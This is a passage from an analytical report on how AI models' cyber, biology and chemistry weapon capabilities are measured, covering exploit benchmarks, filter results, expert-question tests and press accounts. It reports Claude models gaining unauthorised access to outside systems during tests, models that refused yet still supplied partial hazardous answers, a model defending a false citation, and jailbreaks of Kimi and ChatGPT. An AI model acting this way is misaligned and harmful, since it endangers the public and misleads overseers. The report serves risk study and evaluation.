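| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total, but nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 60–70% are. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

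The official score also excludes some successes that would be just as useful to an attacker. In 69 cases, Mythos Preview took control through a flaw other than the intended one, often a nearby one that it found while analyzing the code. Wang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, since some of the software was old and the models may already have had information about other flaws in it.

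The defences make the biggest difference. With them on, Mythos Preview's successful exploits fell from 157 to 45, and the four weakest models had none. A model that looks moderately dangerous against undefended software may be harmless against a normal configuration. The researchers reran only the tasks that had already succeeded, once each, so more attempts might have raised these numbers.

The ranking is less exact than the table suggests, for two reasons. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself and gave the model an extra instruction file that the others did not get, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Opus 4.7 also often stopped early because it concluded that the flaw was not exploitable, which partly explains its low score.

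### The models of autumn 2026

With its safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%) on *ExploitBench*, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the 18 flaws it could exploit, which works out to roughly 30% of all its runs. The two rates are only loosely comparable because half of Mythos 5.1's runs included prompts to keep trying.

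Success rates on a second test rose within the year. Models receive a collection of crashes in Firefox 147 and have to pick a usable one and turn it into an exploit. Anthropic earlier reported that Opus 4.6 did this twice in several hundred attempts and that Mythos Preview did it 181 times. In the September results, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245.

The score is already 98%, so this test can no longer distinguish between stronger models. It also leaves out the browser's process sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Because the model can choose which crash to develop, the 245 successes may involve fewer than 245 different flaws.

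The results are much weaker when the model has to find the flaw itself. In another of Anthropic's tests, models search fully patched open-source programs for unknown flaws, from about 830 starting points and without hints. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-related crash in 78.7% of trials, but gained control over what the program did next on only 17 targets, about 2%. Mythos 5 did so on 13 and Opus 5 on 4, although both found crashes about as often as Mythos 5.1.

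Recent progress has therefore been mainly in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. It placed the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend on security benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing. It found the evidence on discovering flaws less clear, because companies had also greatly increased their spending on searching for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

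These figures lag behind the newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Anthropic released both on November 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos is available to approved organisations.

### What happens with the filters on

GPT-5.5 wrote 120 exploits with OpenAI's default filters off, but none when Wang and colleagues ran it with the filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools. In the rest, the model did not get past initial exploration.

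This is strong evidence that the filters stop someone who simply asks, but Wang and colleagues used their ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's system card describes jailbreaking the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". When the filters flag a request, the service usually passes it to the older Opus 4.8. They flagged Anthropic's exploit tests so consistently that the company expects Fable 5.1 to perform on such tasks almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does.

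### Why cheap checking makes a low success rate usable

A model that is right 2% of the time would be useless as an adviser, but it can still be useful for writing exploits because the failures are easy to discard. If one attempt costs $c$, checking the result costs $v$ and the chance of success is $p$, then one working result costs on average

$$\frac{c + v}{p}$$

Suppose each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time. If a machine can check the results for free, a working exploit costs $2,500 on average. If each check instead requires $5,000 of materials and laboratory time, a working result costs an average of $252,500 at the same success rate, and checking accounts for 99% of that.

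The costs in *ExploitBench* show the same effect. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 cost about $10 a run. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost roughly $1,200, and they produced an exploit for one flaw. Mythos Preview cost about $204 a run, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. The two models therefore cost about the same per exploited flaw, even though GPT-5.5 nearly always failed and Mythos Preview often succeeded. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use.

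GPT-5.5's one success came on a flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5 may have been unable to exploit most of the other flaws however often it tried, so an attacker who spent another $1,200 on it might not get a second exploit.

An average success rate doesn't show whether repeated attempts will help. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts may have a one-in-ten chance on every flaw, so that retrying helps, or it may always exploit one flaw in ten and never the other nine, so that retrying wastes money. In *ExploitGym*, when Anthropic extended the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 stalled at about 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. Easy checking helps a capable model produce more working exploits, but it can't make up for abilities that a weaker model lacks.

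How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will take any victim can try hundreds of flaws and use the ones for which the model can write a working exploit. Someone who wants to break into a particular company needs an exploit for the software that company runs, and the model may not be able to write it.

The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. If a jailbreak cut the success rate by 40%, as in the preliminary test on long biology tasks, a $2,000 exploit would cost about $3,300, which would hardly deter anyone. Detection is a more serious obstacle, because each further attempt on a commercial service gives the filters and the provider's staff another chance to detect the attack. Attackers can repeat attempts most safely on a model they run privately, which for now means an open-weight model some months behind the best closed ones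 in cybersecurity.

### What an attack needs besides an exploit

Attackers can easily check whether an exploit works only if they have a copy of the target. Anyone can download Firefox or set up a Windows machine, but copies of a hospital's internal network or a factory's control system are much harder to get. Against the real target, a failed attempt may crash the system or alert its owners. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one try, so reliable exploits are more valuable than erratic ones.

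An N-day exploit also fails against any machine that has the update. The grading accounts for this by requiring Firefox exploits to fail on the patched version. An attacker therefore has to find unpatched machines before their owners install the update. Xiao and colleagues expect the greatest exposure in systems that are slow or hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial controls.

They also list delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate work. Neither half of their test produced a complete attack. The Firefox exploits take over the JavaScript engine, but an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits require an existing account on the machine.

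Some tests cover longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks in which a model has to move from machine to machine to reach a goal. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had done so. On a similar set of end-to-end tasks from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. The remaining steps are therefore still an obstacle, but models can sometimes complete them.

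Exploits against smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, leave fewer remaining steps because the exploit itself moves the money. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had attacked in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had to find each flaw themselves and had eight tries per contract in a local simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that exploited all 12, for simulated proceeds of $35 million at the prices on the days of the real thefts.

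### Attacks on real systems

Models have also broken into real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

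In the best-documented criminal case, Google's analysts found a zero-day exploit that criminals were planning to use against many victims at once (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, May 11, 2026). It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid username and password. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed someone had developed with AI.

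Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence is mostly the style of the code, which included textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google does add that language models spot this kind of mistake better than traditional scanning tools do.

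The exploit may never have been used successfully against anyone. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals made implementation mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit's use.

Other attackers already take advantage of how easily exploit code can be tested. Google observed a group it calls APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test proofs of concept, which Google considers impractical at that scale without AI. Google does not say how many of the proofs of concept worked. It also found that attackers, like other users, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting.

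Google does not believe the criminals behind the zero-day used its model, Gemini, and has not named another. The criminals may have jailbroken a commercial model or run an open-weight one. They may not have needed to do either to find the flaw, because attackers and defenders make the same request when they ask a model to look for flaws in open-source code. Anthropic allows such requests on Fable 5.1 at every level of access.

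## Biology and chemistry questions with known answers

Researchers can test exploit code by running it, but they cannot test a virology protocol on a computer. The simplest substitute is to ask a model questions that specialists have already answered. Models have outscored the typical specialist on hard virology questions since 2024, so the dispute is now about how well a high score predicts whether a model can give usable help.

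### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Each question describes a practical laboratory experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions with web searches and dropped those the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

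In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. A blind guess therefore succeeds about one time in 15 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, tested as sold, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

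The 22.1% makes the experts look worse than they were, because the scoring rule magnifies small differences. If a question has $n$ statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$, the chance of full credit is

$$q^n$$

On a question with six statements, a person who judges about 78% of the statements correctly earns full credit about 22% of the time, while a model that judges about 87% correctly earns it about 43% of the time. This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, which real ones are not, but o3's doubled score is compatible with a modest lead on each statement.

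### Scores in 2026

When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biological filters, but the model kept its trained refusals. The later version refused none of the questions on the VCT and scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken it.

SecureBio also uses three newer tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on work with viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. It requires free-text answers, and a rubric lists what they must contain and which errors disqualify them.

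In June, SecureBio tested the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, with filters off and trained refusals in place. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives later scores for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and 12 other open-weight models, all tested as released.

| Test | Model | Safeguards during the test | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
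| VCT, 322 questions | o3 | As sold | 43.8% | 22.1% on average |
| VCT, 322 questions | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | 52.0% | 22.1% on average |
| VCT, 322 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | About 54% | 22.1% on average |
| VCT, new version, 107 text questions | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, as released | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| VCT, new version, 107 text questions | Beam | Open-weight, as released | 52% | 21.1% |
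| Human pathogens | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | 64.7% | Median below 31% |
| Human pathogens | Beam | Open-weight, as released | 61% | Median below 31% |
| Molecular biology | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | 56.2% | Median below 33% |
| Molecular biology | GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | About 60% | Median below 33% |
| World-Class Bio | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | 53.2% | Average below 14% |
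| World-Class Bio | GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | Filters off, refusals kept | 68% | Average below 14% |

The table does not show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI counted a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer, so a cautious model could lose points on questions it knew how to answer. Reflection AI also left out the 172 questions that need an image, out of 279 in SecureBio's July 2026 version of the test.

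Even one model's results vary with the version and the test set-up. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59%, while its pre-release version scored 53.2% in April.

VCT scores have risen steadily but not dramatically since o3, by about ten points in a little over a year. Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason the gain is not larger. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. If the experts' answer is wrong, a model loses marks for answering correctly. Nobody has published an estimate of how many questions have wrong answers in the key, so the highest score a perfect virologist could reach is unknown.

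Refusals also make the rankings harder to interpret. On the human-pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If the questions they answered were easier than the rest, the comparison overstates their ability.

Some refusals also came with at least part of the answer. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 longer computer-based tasks, including one on getting past DNA-synthesis screening. The model partly or fully refused in 23% of its attempts at that task, but in those attempts it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In a planning task for protein design, every run contained a refusal, yet many of the "safer" alternatives the model then offered met a good share of the grading criteria for the original request. An automated count of refusals would have recorded these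 runs as safe.

A customer may not be able to get all of this knowledge from the model. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio tested it on a set of high-risk biological requests with the safeguards on. It refused 66% of them, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

### The UK institute's comparison with PhD-level experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private test sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. PhD-level experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set.

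Models in 2022 scored about 40% below the biology experts, and the best models in 2025 scored about 60% above them. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so the 2025 models got roughly 61% of the marks, 23 points more than the experts. AISI describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", so the 60% lead applies only to biology.

On troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and every frontier model AISI now tests beats them. The most advanced models score almost 90% higher than the experts, which would be a score of about 83% relative to the 44% biology baseline.

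AISI added a harder test that includes images. Its questions cover problems a beginner meets when following a protocol, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading, and are worded the way a beginner would ask for help. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models did far worse than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when some outscored the experts.

AISI does not name the models. It sometimes tested them before release or with safeguards that differed from the public version, and it does not say which conditions apply to which score. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given result came from a helpful-only model, an unfiltered one or the public version. AISI reports that the forbidden information its jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. If that holds generally,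 the difference between these versions matters less for a skilled attacker than for an ordinary customer.

The comparison group is weaker than "PhD-level" suggests. It included professionals whom AISI considered equivalent to PhD holders, for example because they had worked for four or more years in biosecurity policy, which need not involve laboratory work. Participants' motivation also affects their scores. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that when AISI paid people a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some who found a question too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on.

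The answers are 100 to 400 words long, so AISI has language models grade them against guidance that experts wrote for each question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check the grader against human experts, typically on 50 answers per question set from each new system. Agreement on their finished sets is usually 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They found no sign that graders score answers from their own model higher.

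The agreement is good, but it only concerns whether an answer contains what the guidance requires. The grader can mark a critically misleading answer wrong, but it is instructed not to use outside knowledge when marking an answer correct. It may therefore not penalize an error that the question's author did not foresee.

### Chemistry

The usual public test in chemistry is WMDP-Chem, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 408 four-option questions on topics from general chemistry to synthesis and procurement. Its creators left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish, so the questions cover background knowledge related to chemical weapons.

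Reflection AI reports scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for open-weight models as released. GLM-5.3 scored highest, and Beam scored 62.4%. A model that guesses at random would get 25%, so a correction for guessing is useful. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + \frac{1 - k}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Beam's score then corresponds to answering half the questions correctly without guessing, and GLM-5.3's to answering 71%. Both estimates are probably a little high, because a model that can rule out one or two options will guess correctly more often than chance.

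Reflection AI compared the probabilities the models assigned to the letters A to D as the next piece of text after each question, so the models did not write any answers. A model that would refuse the question in conversation still gets a score this way, so the results are closer to an unrestricted model's than "as released" implies. The models also could not reason before answering, which probably lowers the scores of those built to do so.

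Reflection AI warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate the capability to make or use chemical weapons. The test does not measure whether a model would help someone in conversation, or whether it could combine its knowledge across a task with many steps. The same caution applies to low scores, since an attacker would let the model think, look things up and try again. Yet Reflection AI reads Beam's 62.4% as a sign of "limited" capability.

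Closed models had reached higher scores some time ago. OpenAI's o1, a publicly available model, scored about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). WMDP cannot do much to distinguish the models of late 2026, since a model from 2024 already beats experts on it so clearly. However, WMDP and AISI's private questions provide most of the answer-key evidence on chemistry, which has no published counterpart to the VCT's long series of scores.

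### Formats, leaks and harmless substitutes

Critics and defenders of these tests mostly agree that models know a great deal, but disagree about whether that knowledge would help someone do harm. AI Frontiers calls the VCT "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" and argues that making such skill available to hundreds of millions of people raises the risk by orders of magnitude. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, concluded that the developers' tests were not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the results made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

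Ho and Berg rate the VCT well above WMDP, whose questions reminded them of a science quiz. WMDP's creators meant it partly for research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Ho and Berg also criticise ProtocolQA, a test in which models look for errors inserted into published protocols. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble real ones, and a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

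The choice of test can also decide whether a model looks superhuman. In April 2025, o3 scored twice the experts' average on the VCT but 78% on ProtocolQA, where experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting common protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%, according to AI Frontiers. All three tests are meant to measure troubleshooting. The VCT's obscure questions and strict scoring seem to widen the gap in the models' favour, since a specialist in one method has little chance with a problem from another, while a model has been trained on text about both. SecureBio's similar explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which models are better at finding than individual virologists are.

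Multiple-choice questions help a model by showing it the possible explanations, so Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open-ended ones. But this help cannot account for most of the models' lead over experts in biology, because the lead is at least as large on World-Class Bio, which has no answer options.

Scores on the same test can also be hard to compare when the format changes. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used a version of SecureBio's virology questions with a single correct option, which is easier to guess. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared that report with STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. For any one test, Google's report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied. The report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3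 met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Readers of such reports often cannot tell how much of the difference between two models' scores comes from how each company ran the test.

Leaked questions are a serious worry for WMDP, because its questions are public and may have ended up in training data. The worry is smaller for the other tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's three newer tests as non-public, and AISI keeps its questions private. Models beat the experts on those too, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the general pattern. SecureBio's questions could still leak, because it shares them with developers such as Reflection AI, who run the tests themselves.

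The questions are also less hazardous than the tasks they are meant to represent. SecureBio excluded the most hazardous virology from the VCT and stresses that the methods it covers are in routine use. A model might therefore do well on these questions and badly on more dangerous work, but the human-pathogen test gives some evidence against that. GPT-5.5 scored about 13 points higher on it than on the VCT, and Beam scored about 9 points higher than on the text-only version. The tests differ in other ways, so this does not show that models are better at dangerous topics, but there is no sign that they know less as the subject gets closer to misuse.

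Ho and Berg suggest that a low score is a good sign of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This is right when the testers have elicited the model's best performance. A capable model can score low if its refusals are counted as errors or if it answers without reasoning first.

### Noticing what has gone wrong

Each VCT question describes an experiment after someone has noticed that it failed, decided which details matter and taken a useful picture. In a real laboratory, these steps may be the hardest. A beginner may not notice that a result looks wrong, or may leave out the detail that explains it, so that even a sound answer from the model addresses a misleading question.

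SecureBio considered a related objection, that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed questions. It replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems likely to stop them there. That answer is reasonable for obvious failures, such as cells dying, but less convincing for a failure that looks like success. AISI's questions in a beginner's words are closer to the real situation, but even in these, someone has already recognised the problem and chosen the image.

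Even in harmless science, AI models can be better at solving set problems than at working out their own approach. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on FrontierScience, a collection of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The model scored 77% on the part modelled on science olympiads and 25% on the part meant to resemble real research. The research tasks may be harder in other ways too, so the difference may not come entirely from how well posed the questions are. Safeguards should matter little for questions like these, though OpenAI did not give the settings with its figures.

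In longer tasks, models have often struggled most with combining the parts. AISI found that models could retrieve the right DNA sequences for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA common in genetic engineering, from high-level instructions alone. But they struggled to design one from start to finish and, for example, joined the sequences in the wrong order. Models may already be getting better at this in work that a computer can check. In a 2026 test, models divided DNA sequences into fragments for later assembly. A program checked the fragments, but nobody assembled them. Of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI ran, 11 solved all ten cases within three attempts. Beam passed 82% of its completed attempts.

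Written tests cannot measure manual skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate this limitation, because virologists do not rank manual skill clearly above other obstacles, and much tacit knowledge, such as knowing why a culture usually fails, is not manual. They think high VCT scores should worry even those who regard tacit knowledge as the main barrier, though perhaps less than the comparison with experts suggests. The virologists who took part in the VCT had little experience that could settle the question. Almost all of those SecureBio asked expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems, but none was using one at work.

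Three biologists from SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the later version proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study, and it correctly interpreted two of the study's figures. Both versions expressed uncertainty more openly than older models such as o3.

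The later version also attributed a claim to a published paper that did not support it. When the biologist asked further questions, the model repeated and reinforced the false conclusion, correcting it only after the biologist pointed out the error. SecureBio treats this as an occasional lapse in otherwise strong work. A user who could not have checked the paper would have found nothing in the conversation to reveal the mistake.

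## Weapons instructions judged by expert readers

Specialists judge complete instructions for a chemical or biological weapon by reading them, because there is no answer key and nobody can responsibly follow them. The *International AI Safety Report* (early 2025) described AI's real effect on such weapons as unclear, citing secrecy requirements and testing prohibitions. More specialists' judgments have become public since then, mostly through the press. Specialists have called biological instructions from several models accurate, at least in part, but they disagree about who could use them. Very few specialists' judgments of chemical instructions are public.

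### Instructions that specialists called accurate

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models for guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they treat as a test case for other viruses. They judged the accuracy of the instructions themselves, found them accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

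That conclusion depends on Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use this case and others to list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a model can put those things into words. But one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed, and growing a virus may require skills that making an explosive does not. The dialogues tested whether a model could describe the work, not whether a newcomer could do it from the description.

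An earlier demonstration went slightly further. In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times investigation. The Times reported that the instructions were accurate. Esvelt packed the unassembled biological components in a box, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. This showed that a specialist could obtain the components, but it did not test the laboratory work.

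CivAI, a group that demonstrates AI risks to policymakers, asked outside biologists and virologists to check what its demonstration app produced. In *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, CivAI co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara says the experts found the steps "by and large correct". Such a procedure may or may not work, since a single wrong step can ruin a long one.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI said in July 2025 that the company's new ChatGPT Agent could, without safeguards, narrow the gap in knowledge and give advice closer to a specialist's. He cited outside experts and OpenAI's own tests.

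Ordinary customers were getting detailed answers around the same time. On July 25, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions were about poisons. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's finding that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI employees thought even a high-school biology student could follow some of the guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

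This is the most worrying verdict in the public record because it concerns a product on sale and people who were not hired to test it. It is also third-hand, since the Journal learned the experts' conclusions from people familiar with the matter, and the published accounts don't name the experts or describe their grading standard. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026) adds that not everyone who asked received answers of this quality and that the number who did is undisclosed. Some users had found ways around the filters, which OpenAI has since strengthened, so the exchanges include both jailbroken and ordinary answers. Nobody has established whether the users were planning attacks or testing the model, though one reportedly spoke of harming family members.

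At least one retelling, CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), opened with a broader claim. It said that hundreds of users had asked and that the chatbot had provided "detailed, workable answers", as if every user had received one. The article explains further down that the experts judged only some of the answers to be deadly accurate.

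OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It said it refers credible threats to law enforcement. In these replies, as Pearl reports them, OpenAI did not address whether the answers were correct.

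The Decoder adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

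### The same transcripts, read differently

The Times investigation names the most expert readers. Scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations, most of them with publicly available chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and printed short extracts.

Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, also worried about experienced users but doubted that an amateur could make a virus, a task he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together.

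Kuhn and Palacios therefore think the main danger comes from people who already have skills, while the OpenAI employees worried about readers with high-school biology. The two views are compatible, because a beginner may understand every sentence of a protocol and still fail in the lab. A judgement that a text is easy to follow is thus weak evidence that its reader would succeed.

The companies' specialists read some of the same conversations and saw little danger. All three companies said the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google's biologists concluded that the Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, contained harmless information that was already public. A spokesperson added that Google's newest models would refuse the more serious requests.

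If the information was already public, as Google argued, then the model had mostly not made it up. The remaining dispute is whether the answers added anything to what books and websites provide, and experts cannot settle that by reading the answers alone.

Judgments of how usable instructions are depend heavily on the assumed reader, as a disagreement over Claude shows. Claude gave Esvelt instructions for a new toxin meant for animals, and he said a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need in order to act. They could both be right, because Esvelt had a trained biologist in mind, while Sanderford was considering what the text provides by itself.

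Some of the most informative tests are also among the hardest to check. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the Times that it answered questions he had not thought to ask, with a "level of deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. Answer keys do not measure this ability to recognise what a plan lacks. But a confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the model. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

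The transcripts also contain partial refusals like those SecureBio found in GPT-5.5. In one conversation, ChatGPT declined a request because the result would be too easy to misuse, and then produced it anyway. OpenAI said this example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. In another test, Claude refused the Times' questions about a microbe and suggested switching to an older version, which then answered in detail. Anthropic said this fallback was deliberate because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

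The Star's reprint also reports that in August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already online. The article does not report whether the advice was correct or whether it helped him.

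### A jailbreak with no reported check of accuracy

*Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, BBC, September 2026) reported that Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also volunteer ideas on other harmful topics and be "inventive and creative".

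Neither adjective means that the answers were correct, and a made-up procedure would also be inventive. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a longer account of the BBC's findings, does not mention a biologist reading the answers or any other check of their accuracy.

Moonshot's reply does not address accuracy either. Mindgard alerted Moonshot on July 27 and published its findings on September 12, but says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked for comment. Moonshot then opened an internal review and told Mindgard that the models had shown a "high refusal rate" in Moonshot's own tests, so the two companies disagree about how easily the models answer. The case is good evidence that someone could get past Kimi's safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the resulting advice would work.

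### What working scientists used Claude for

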